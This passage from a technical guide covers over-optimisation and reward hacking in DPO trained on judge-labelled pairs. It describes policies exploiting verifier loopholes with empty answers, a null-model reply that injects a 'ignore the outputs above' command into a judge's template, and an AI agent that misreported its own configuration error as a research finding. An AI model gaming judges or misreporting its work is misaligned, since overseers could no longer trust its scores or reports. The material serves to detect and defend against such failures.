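Real judges can do more damage than this. In 2022, before DPO existed, Gao and colleagues measured how much. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they used 90% of those to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and used the large model's score as the measure of true quality.

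The large model's score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, two formulas fit the true score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the small reward model. For best-of-*n* sampling, true quality peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). At twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large, true quality falls back to its starting level.

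Larger reward models and more training data raised the policy's peak quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize more, and its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. With the penalty, training ended closer to the starting policy, but true quality at any given distance from that policy was no higher than without it. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping in their experiments, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

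### What makes quality fall

Gao and colleagues note that independent, normally distributed errors cannot produce a decline, so the errors of their reward models must have been of a different kind.

The judge's errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with such errors, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model, even under a KL penalty. This can happen because making a rare output more common adds little KL divergence. For example, if the reference model writes a certain output once in a million attempts and the judge overrates it by 1,000 points, a policy that writes it 1% of the time gains 10 points of average reward for a KL divergence of only 0.08. The other 99%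 of its outputs are no better than the reference model's.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed, loosening the KL penalty lets the best policy become as useful as one likes. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, so heavy tails are more a risk with future judges than an explanation of present failures.

Quality can also fall because the judge overrates a feature that the policy can easily produce. Suppose quality again has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge measures it perfectly except that it always gives the top score to outputs containing a certain phrase. The phrase appears in 1% of outputs, and those outputs are only average in quality.

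| Candidates | Chosen output contains the phrase | Average quality of the chosen output |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 1.11 |
| 20 | 18% | 1.53 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.92 |
| 400 | 98% | 0.05 |

Up to a point, a larger pool helps because it contains better outputs. Beyond that point it mostly helps the judge find the phrase. (In the experiments on best-against-worst pairing, the decline with hundreds of candidates came mainly from the rejected outputs, which this example does not cover.)

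Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-*n* sampling to an auction won by the bidder who most overestimated the prize. They describe four patterns as *n* grows: quality may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses outputs with both a judge's score and a true score to estimate where quality peaks. It assumes that quality changes direction only once, which isn't guaranteed. If the judge overrates outputs containing a certain phrase, but those outputs vary in quality and the judge ranks them correctly among themselves, quality recovers in very large pools.

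They also reduce the harm with soft best-of-*n*, which picks each output with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score) instead of always taking the top scorer. With λ = 1, output A from the eight-candidate example would be chosen 40% of the time, B 20% and C 16%. The experiments selected answers for users and did not build training pairs, but developers could choose the better output of a pair in the same way.

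### Over-optimisation in DPO itself

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization also occurs in DPO, even though DPO does not query a reward model during training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. For each size, they tried seven values of β and three losses. They then used GPT-4 to compare each policy's summaries with those in the dataset.

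As β fell and the policies moved further from the reference model, the win rate rose and then dropped. With loose KL limits, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies did best after about 25% of one epoch and then got worse, while their KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model moved furthest and began to deteriorate almost immediately. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates.

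People ranked these pairs, so a reward model's errors did not cause the decline. A team that labels pairs with a judge should expect the same curve, plus the effects of the judge's errors. The 25% figure may not apply to other data, because it comes from one dataset of summaries written by people and other models. With pairs made from the policy's own outputs, the peak could come earlier or later.

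The results support two remedies: raising β, or saving several checkpoints within the first epoch and keeping the best one. Developers can't choose that checkpoint from training statistics, because neither the DPO loss nor the policy's accuracy in ranking the pairs predicted the win rate.

Another option is to replace the DPO loss with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which uses a squared error that is smallest when the implicit reward gap reaches a fixed target. Widening the gap past that target increases the loss. In the same experiments, IPO policies stayed closer to the reference model at the same β and were less prone to over-optimisation, with the largest showing little or none.

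### DPO amplifies what separates the pairs

A small bias in the labels can become a large one in the policy. Suppose half of the reference model's outputs are long and half are short, and the judge slightly prefers long ones, so that 60% of the chosen outputs and 40% of the rejected ones are long. If length is the only feature that matters, the best DPO policy's odds of producing a long output are (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 times the reference model's when β is 1, and 2.25^(1/β) times in general.

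| β | Share of long outputs after full training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.3 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 99.97% |

Training normally stops long before the policy reaches this solution, and other features compete with length. But training still pushes the policy in that direction, and the usual β of 0.1 leaves a lot of room for amplification. DPO amplifies real signs of quality in the same way, so a team can't turn amplification off without also losing what it wants the policy to learn.

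In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that reducing many human preferences to one score preserves features that are easy to detect, such as length, formatting and agreement with the user. A language model used as a judge adds its own blind spots.

#### Length

Length is the best-documented case, and answers grew longer in the experiments by both Lanchantin and colleagues and Tsai and colleagues.

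Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of an output alone predicts a policy's implicit reward for it. Length predicted the reward much better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and at every size it predicted better when the KL limit was tight. They suggest that a policy with little capacity or a tight KL limit learns the simplest feature first. A stronger KL limit therefore reduces the total drift, but length may make up a larger part of what the policy learns.

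The study also added a length correction to the loss of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The policy then did better on length-adjusted win rate, but it still over-optimised, perhaps more than before, and did worse than ordinary DPO when the KL limit was tight. It could still exploit features other than length.

Developers can instead remove the bias from the pairs. If the longer output is chosen in 6,000 pairs and the shorter one in 4,000, dropping 2,000 of the 6,000 leaves 8,000 pairs in which being longer doesn't predict being chosen. The chosen and rejected outputs may still differ in average length, so that is worth checking too. But some long answers are better because they contain more, and balancing removes part of that signal.

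There is little evidence on how much length matching helps. It did not clearly lower attack rates in the safety experiments of *More is Less*, but the labels in those experiments depended on which model had written the output. Length matching takes so little effort that it is worth using anyway, but no one should expect it to remove other biases.

#### Format and wording

Some judges reward outputs that only look like answers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested models that mark mathematical answers right or wrong by comparing them with a reference answer. One of them, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers but accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%.

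Wording can have a similar effect. Wahi reports a case from a production system that used a judge's verdicts to revise a prompt automatically. One revision raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying words the judge favored, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. No model's weights changed in this case, but if a judge favors certain words that strongly, a policy trained on its preference pairs will learn to use them.

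Rejecting empty or malformed outputs before scoring stops the crudest cases. For subtler ones, developers can have the judge score the same content with and without headings or bullet points, then set the minimum score gap for a preference pair above any difference the formatting makes.

#### Sycophancy

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user who is wrong. A common explanation is that people prefer agreement, so models learn sycophancy from human preference labels. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on three datasets of human comparisons. A language model graded how strongly each response endorsed the user's claims and whether the claims deserved that endorsement.

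| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak and often strongest where the user was right, which counts against the simple explanation. Invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena were one exception, with the more agreeable response leading by 23.4 percentage points. For the same kind of claim in Community Alignment, it trailed by 2.3 points.

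A weak preference may still do harm. Among the HH-RLHF pairs whose responses differed in agreeableness, people preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time, almost the same imbalance as in the length example. A reward model could learn from such data to favor agreement in general, including where it isn't good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the labels, so they don't show whether this happens.

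Researchers trained models on the verdicts of prompted judges. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favor agreement, and had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for them. Their prompt did not mention sycophancy, yet the rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one policy on a rubric that emphasized it and another on a rubric that emphasized its opposite.

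After 1,000 steps of GRPO, the policies trained on the emphasized values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and their counterparts in 36.9%. A policy trained with a neutral judge did so in 37.9%. The gap between the two groups was 0.3 points after 10 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, so it was still growing when training ended. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions. The experiment used a single 3-billion-parameter model and no DPO, but the rubric problem applies equally to a judge that ranks pairs.

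Developers can read the rubric for phrases that reward validating the user, and add a criterion for correcting false claims. They can also collect prompts in which the user is wrong and count how often the chosen output agrees with the user and the rejected one doesn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend rebalancing the data for such cases before training.

### Outputs that no pair covers

The DPO loss depends only on outputs that appear in pairs. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that if a policy minimizes the loss, so do many others that behave completely differently on outputs outside the pairs.

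Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and the rejected output a probability of 2% each. A policy that gives them 4% and 1% has the same loss as one that gives them 0.4% and 0.1%, because the ratio is the same. But the second policy gives other outputs 4.5 percentage points more probability than the first, and the loss is the same whether those outputs are excellent or gibberish. Real outputs have far smaller probabilities, but the same argument applies.

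In practice, the text in the pairs affects which outputs become more likely, because a language model uses the same parameters for all its outputs. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair for one step, the chosen output and one with a similar meaning became more likely, while unrelated outputs hardly changed in probability. After a step on a whole dataset, many chosen outputs became less likely, which the researchers attribute to interference between similar texts. Training on an output that the judge overrated can therefore make similar outputs more common, including some that the judge would have scored correctly.

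β limits drift less directly in DPO than the KL penalty does in reinforcement learning, where the penalty applies to the outputs the policy currently generates. In DPO, β only sets how far the log-probabilities of the responses in the pairs have to move, and a larger value helps by reducing that distance. Developers can check how far the policy has drifted by sampling from it during training and estimating its KL divergence from the reference model. Adding fresh outputs from the current policy to the pairs addresses the problem more directly, but the judge still has to score those outputs correctly.

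### Which flaws a policy finds

Most judges have flaws that no policy ever exploits. Lyu and colleagues try to predict which ones a policy will exploit by multiplying two rates that developers can measure before training: how often the policy produces a given empty answer, and how often the judge accepts it. They call the product *exposure*.

In one study, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. The model almost never produced empty answers on its own, with only 19 of 174,760 responses containing one of the 14 patterns they studied. So before the GRPO training, they added the patterns to a short round of supervised fine-tuning, at different rates.

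Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure spread first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six. The three runs without added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

Training exploited the judge's errors only on hard problems. On a hard problem, an empty answer that the judge accepts may be the only output in its GRPO group to earn a reward, while on an easy problem it competes with several correct solutions.

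The same reasoning should apply to DPO pairs, although Lyu and colleagues did not test DPO. Suppose a policy gives a certain empty answer 0.1% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. With eight candidates per prompt, about 290 of 60,000 prompts (0.5%) will have at least one accepted empty answer. On a hard prompt with no correct candidate, that empty answer becomes the chosen output. Offline DPO can only reinforce the cases already in the dataset, whereas online training produces more of them as the pattern spreads. Developers can look for such patterns by reading the chosen outputs for prompts on which the policy usually fails.

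Fixing one flaw may not be enough. In four further runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected one of the patterns, and each time the policy exploited another. A more accurate judge can also be exploited more often. R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate on ordinary answers than the model it was trained from (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original model in only one.

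### How errors grow over rounds

Training in rounds usually gives better policies than a single pass, but each round carries forward what the policy learned from wrong labels in earlier rounds. Fu and Xue (2026) measured this effect in *TPMM-DPO* by randomly reversing some of the labels in each round. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds, using human-labelled pairs in the first and pairs ranked by the reward model UltraRM-13B in the others. The policy from each round became the reference model for the next. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the policy's answers to those of the starting model.

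| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |

Every round helped when no labels were reversed. When 10% were reversed, the third round undid part of the gain, and the win rate on prompts from a different dataset dropped from 57.4% to 51.1%. A judge's real errors could do more harm than these reversals, because random mistakes partly cancel out, while a bias shifts the labels in the same direction every time.

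The last column shows the remedy that Fu and Xue propose. The reference model is a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far, instead of the latest policy. This helped even when no labels were reversed, so it does more than correct noise. The result comes from one small model and one judge.

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why the choice of reference model matters so much. Suppose two outputs, A and B, start out equally likely, and the judge prefers A 60% of the time. With IPO and a KL penalty of 0.1, one round raises A's share to 73%. If the reference model stays fixed, A's share remains at 73% in later rounds. If each policy becomes the next reference model, every round counts the same preference again without any new evidence, and A's share rises to 88% after two rounds, 95% after three and more than 99.99%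 after ten.

If the judge's preferences are circular, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the policy can instead swing between outputs without settling. In theory, it helps to keep the reference model close to the original, make smaller updates, and include some candidates from other sources. Chen and colleagues show that DPO behaves similarly, but they simulate the updates on four responses at a time rather than training language models. The practical evidence is less clear, since updating the reference model made collapse less likely in the mathematics experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues. A merged reference is a reasonable compromise because it moves with the policy but retains part of the original.

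A strong KL limit in the offline phase may not protect a later online phase. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at three values of β, which sets the strength of the KL limit, then continued with reinforcement learning against the average score of three reward models. Their measure of damage, which adds up how far the reward model's score ran ahead of accuracy on school mathematics, was 31 for the lowest β, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the highest.

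This is weak evidence that a high β is harmful. Each value had only one run, and the penalty during the online phase also depended on β, so the effects of the two phases can't be separated. The paper's explanation is that a high β makes the policy's outputs less varied, but the three policies hardly differed in variety, and the paper's own derivation implies the opposite. The result is still a reason to check a policy again when online training begins, even after a cautious DPO phase.

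### A case without visible exploitation

Kim and colleagues report no sign of over-optimisation in an experiment where it might have appeared. They started from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT and the pairs in UltraFeedback. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 outputs, and a Skywork reward model compared them with the original chosen output and picked the best as the new chosen output. After a round of DPO, they repeated the process with the improved policy.

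The second-round policy beat one trained on the original pairs in 58.6% of comparisons. The same reward model decided these comparisons, so they could not have revealed outputs that it overrated. The researchers therefore also looked at benchmarks of knowledge, truthfulness, mathematics and instruction following. These would show whether the policy had lost abilities, but probably not whether it had become wordier or more flattering.

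The result is still plausible. Sixteen candidates is a modest number, the policy trained for only two rounds, and each round's policy had a win rate of just 52 to 53% against the previous one. The result also agrees with Fu and Xue's experiment, where the policy kept improving across rounds when no labels were reversed. With a good judge and moderate optimization, the real improvement can easily outweigh the errors. The damage in the other experiments mostly came with loose KL limits, long training, very large pools or deliberately planted flaws.

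### Refreshing the judge

A judge that stays the same over many rounds has to score outputs that are less and less like the ones it learned from. Developers can update it with labels on the policy's latest outputs. None of these experiments tested this in DPO, but the scaling experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that the update would need new labels rather than more training on the old ones. Training a reward model on four times as many comparisons improved the final policy substantially, but training it for four epochs instead of one on the same comparisons did not improve the policy.

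A team without enough new labels to retrain the judge can still check after each round how often the judge agrees with people at each score gap. If agreement has fallen at a given gap, the team can raise the minimum gap for keeping a pair, use a different judge for the next round, or stop training.

The new labels should come from people or from programs that check the answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that when a judge and a policy adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. A judge trained on its own verdicts gets no information about which of the policy's outputs it overrates.

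## Checking the trained model before accepting it

After DPO, the judge that ranked the training pairs will usually score the policy's outputs higher than before. The policy was trained on that judge's preferences, so the score would rise even if the policy had learned only the judge's mistakes. A second judge provides better evidence, but only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

If true quality and the training judge's error contribute equally to its scores, a 2-point rise in the trained model's score reflects only about 1 point of quality. A second judge with equally large but unrelated errors would show a rise of 1 point. If the second judge's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's, it would show a rise of 1.5 points, and a team that relied on it would overstate the improvement by half.

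### Related judges

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of overlap. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small base model on each set of answers. The three large models judged these student models against each other on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions.

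For each pair of students, the preference leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with its average win rate from both teachers. A score of 20% means that the win rate from its own teacher is 20% above that average. If two students are equally good, this means each teacher gives its own student a win rate of 60% instead of 50%. The last column of the table converts the other scores in the same way. Those scores all come from Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

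| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage score | Win rate for an equally good student |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62% |
| Source trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% | 60–61% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% | 54% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% | 51% |
| Same model, but it only ranked pairs for DPO | 5.2% | 53% |

The last row is closest to the procedure for model-ranked pairs, because the large models wrote none of the training text and only chose the better of two responses per prompt. The bias was much smaller than with imitation, but the experiment covered only one round. Larger candidate pools and more rounds select more strongly for the judge's preferences, so they could produce more leakage.

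The 23.6% is an average over two benchmarks for one pair of students. Across all six pairs, the score for using the same model ranged from −0.1% to 27.9%, and it was close to zero whenever the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama. The score only measures how far two judges differ, so a score near zero could mean that neither teacher was biased or that both favored the same features.

The judges could not reliably identify outputs from their own students, but a small classifier trained to do this picked the right student out of three 82% of the time. The students had therefore learned patterns that the judges favored but did not recognize. When another model rewrote the outputs to remove differences in style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

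A relation between judges can be easy to miss. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, so a reward model trained on those ratings is related to the GPT-4 Turbo judge in AlpacaEval 2, even if different developers made them. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as both rater and final judge in their main runs, and their trained 8-billion-parameter policy beat Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on every win rate they reported. A small model that beats one nearly nine times its size on a judged benchmark should also be tested on tasks with known answers.

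### Self-preference

Judges may also favor their own outputs, which matters when the evaluation judge is related to the policy. Early studies reported a strong effect, but Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that most of it had another cause. A model that answers a question wrongly is often bad at judging answers to it too, so it may vote for its own wrong answer because it is uncertain. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge voted for it. On average, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

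The remaining preference for their own answers was larger in stronger judges. On AlpacaEval prompts, Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no excess preference for their own answers. The excess was 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models on pairs of answers that two other judges had scored almost equally, and also found that more capable models were often more biased. Having the judge compare the answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

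Self-preference depends on the task. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, showed no strong pattern of it among leading models, while every model tested in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) favored its own descriptions of images. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story constraints, which carry no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told where each set came from. Judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's, even when the labels were false.

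For the final evaluation, a team should use a judge from a different model family than either the policy or the training judge, remove model names from the text it reads, and run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses.

### What the null-model result shows

An automatic judge can also fail completely. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested "null models" that return the same fixed reply to every instruction. AlpacaEval 2 puts both models' answers into a template for the judge. The researchers wrote the fixed reply to look like the end of its own answer field, followed by a command to ignore the outputs above and a fake task with two empty answers. With two identical answers, the judge picked the first, and the researchers had written the reply so that this choice counted as a win for the null model.

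This reply had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. An automatic search for text to put in front of it raised the rate to 86.5%. The best verified result for a real model at the time was 57.5%. The search used instructions from UltraFeedback, so it did not need access to the benchmark's instructions.

The null model's result shows that a high win rate alone cannot prove that a model answers the question. Controlling for length does not solve this, and it raised the null model's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because the reply was short. But the result does not suggest that ordinary DPO runs get their win rates from replies like this one. The reply had to be deliberately constructed, and a policy would hardly ever produce anything like it among its candidates. Zheng and colleagues also tried fixed replies that merely praised themselves, and these won less than 1% of comparisons.

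A team can test for this with little effort by pairing each answer with the instruction from a different prompt and having the judge score it again. If the scores don't drop sharply, the judge is scoring something other than whether the answer fits the question.

### Checks on every checkpoint

The first checks need no human labels, so a team can run them on every saved checkpoint. The table shows a hypothetical run. Both judges compare the policy's outputs with the starting model's on the same held-out prompts, because the two judges' raw scores are on different scales.

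| Share of epoch | Win rate, training judge | Win rate, unrelated judge | Average length (words) | KL divergence (nats) | Known-answer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 240 | 0 | 62.0% |
| 25% | 62% | 58% | 255 | 6 | 62.3% |
| 50% | 70% | 61% | 280 | 14 | 61.8% |
| 75% | 76% | 61% | 330 | 27 | 60.9% |
| 100% | 81% | 57% | 395 | 45 | 58.7% |

The win rate measured by the training judge rises throughout training, but the win rate measured by the unrelated judge stops rising halfway. The 50% checkpoint is the best candidate because the 75% checkpoint does no better with the unrelated judge, writes longer answers and has moved further from the reference model. Picking the best of many checkpoints also selects for the unrelated judge's errors, so the final comparison should use new prompts.

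The team can then check length and format by recording the average answer length, the share of answers with headings or lists, and the most common opening phrases. It should report both the ordinary and the length-controlled win rate, since either alone can be misleading.

The third measurement is the log-probability of the chosen outputs in held-out pairs, divided by the number of tokens. DPO often lowers it, so a small fall is normal. A fall of 0.2 nats per token makes each token about 18% less probable on average and lowers the log-probability of a 300-token answer by 60 nats. The lost probability has gone to other outputs, possibly ones that no pair covered. If the unrelated judge's win rate is also flat, someone should read a few dozen new outputs to find out what replaced the chosen ones.

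The fourth measurement is the KL divergence from the reference model. Wahi cites a bound that gives this number some scale. Picking the best of *n* outputs from the reference model produces a divergence of at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.2 nats for 8 outputs and 3.2 for 64. Reaching the 14 nats in the example by selection alone would take more than three million outputs. This doesn't make 14 nats a failure, because training also changes wording that has no effect on quality, and longer answers add to the total. KL divergence is most useful for choosing between checkpoints with similar win rates, where the one closer to the reference model is the safer choice.

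### Tasks with known answers

A judge's preferences cannot affect a test that a program scores against known answers. Suitable tests include mathematics, factual questions, code with unit tests and instructions that a program can check. They should also cover abilities the preference pairs did not target, because training can damage those without anyone noticing.

The starting model and the trained policy should answer the same questions, so that the team can count the questions that only one of them gets right. Suppose the trained policy gets 40 of 1,000 questions right that the starting model got wrong, and gets 60 wrong that the starting model got right. Accuracy falls by 2 percentage points. If the two models were equally good, the difference between these two counts would have a standard deviation of about √100 = 10 questions. The observed difference of 20 is twice that, so the loss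 is probably real, but the team should confirm it with more questions.

### A blind human comparison

A high rank on a benchmark index does not guarantee that people would accept a model's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, not even the two that top its capabilities index.

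People should therefore compare the best checkpoint with the starting model on a random sample of new prompts. They see both outputs in random order, without model names or scores. For a win rate *p* measured on *n* prompts, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When the win rate is near 50%, the margin of error is 6.9 percentage points with 200 comparisons and 4.9 with 400. If people prefer the trained policy in 56% of 200 comparisons, the interval runs from 49% to 63%, which includes 50%, meaning no improvement. The same 56% from 400 comparisons gives an interval of 51% to 61%. If the true win rate is 55%, the interval from 400 comparisons will lie entirely above 50% only about half the time. A second person's label on the same pair does not count as another comparison.

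The margin of error depends on the number of comparisons, not the size of the training set, so people can label enough outputs for a check even when they cannot label enough for training. Yang, Hu and colleagues estimated that human scoring of the 2,000 responses in their study would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, or $2.50 to $3.75 per response. At those rates, 400 comparisons of two responses would cost $2,000 to $3,000, while labelling 60,000 training pairs would cost $300,000 to $450,000, and each further round would need new labels.

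Some of the labels should go where the training judge is most likely to be wrong. These cases include the policy's highest-scoring outputs, because selection favors outputs that the judge overrates. They also include prompts where the training judge prefers the trained policy but the unrelated judge prefers the starting model. If people side with the unrelated judge on most of these prompts, the policy has probably exploited the training judge's errors.

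Adding these extra labels to the random sample without weighting them would distort the overall win rate. Suppose the two judges disagree on 20% of prompts, and people label 100 pairs from that group and 100 from the rest. The trained policy wins 30% of the first group and 60% of the second. The overall win rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 60% = 54%, but pooling all 200 labels would give 45%.

### What failures look like

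| Measurements | Likely problem | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's win rate rises, unrelated judge's is flat or falls | Over-optimisation | An earlier checkpoint or a higher β |
| Ordinary win rate rises, length-controlled win rate does not | The policy mainly learned to write more | Balance the pairs by length and retrain |
| Several samples for one prompt are nearly identical, or many answers share an opening | Collapse onto a few patterns | An earlier checkpoint, then read the chosen outputs for the pattern |
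| Win rates rise, accuracy on factual questions falls | The judge rewards confident or fluent errors, or the pairs omit factual tasks | Add pairs whose correct order a program can check |
| Both judges' win rates rise, people see no difference | The judges share a bias | Replace the judge and rank the candidates again |

A win rate may not reveal repetition, because the judge sees each answer separately. Praising the question at the start of an answer can look fine once and become tiresome when every answer does it. To detect this, the team can sample four outputs for each of 100 prompts, measure the share of phrases that are repeated within and across prompts, and compare it with the starting model's share.

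A policy that gives better explanations but gets more facts wrong could have an unchanged human win rate. Before training, the team should therefore set the largest acceptable drop in score on the known-answer tasks, and reject any policy that exceeds it, whatever its win rate.

### When people cannot judge even a sample

Experts who cannot grade a whole output may still be able to check parts of it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models under test. A reviewer could find that error by looking at the empty runs, without judging the research as a whole. Epoch's staff graded such work item by item, using the rubric they would use for a human colleague.

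A team can also test whether an output does its job. If the policy writes summaries, the team can check whether another model can answer questions about the original text from the summary alone. If the policy writes plans for a simulator, the team can run them in the simulator. These tests are independent of the training judge only if the judge did not use them to score the candidates.

If the team can't check anything directly, its only evidence is how much judges from different model families agree and how well they rank constructed pairs whose order is known. The judges may still share a mistake, so it makes sense to train less, with a higher β and a single round, and to accept the policy only for uses where an undetected error would do little harm. If even that risk is too high, the team should keep the starting model.

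### What the documentation should state

Someone outside the team can only assess a model-labelled dataset if its documentation shows where the preferences came from. Li and colleagues point out that most developers do not disclose their models' training data, which makes related judges hard to detect. The name of the judge is therefore not enough. The documentation should state:

- the source of the prompts, and which model versions wrote the candidates, with their sampling settings;
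- the judge's exact version, its grading prompt if it has one, and what is known about the labels it was trained on, including any model that supplied them;
- how many candidates each prompt had, the pairing rule, the threshold, and how many pairs and prompts each filter removed;
- the judge's score and the source model for both outputs in every pair, so that others can apply a different threshold or look for shortcuts;
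- how often people agreed with the judge at different score gaps, on how many pairs, and who those people were;
- the average lengths of chosen and rejected outputs, and the mix of tasks before and after filtering.

Developers who also report results for a policy trained on the data should name the evaluation judge and any relation it has to the training judge. They should say how they picked the checkpoint, how many runs they made and how many human comparisons support the win rate. Tsai and colleagues published their rating prompt and pairing procedure. They also disclosed that every result came from a single run and that GPT-4o was both the teacher and the final judge, so readers can discount the win rates accordingly.
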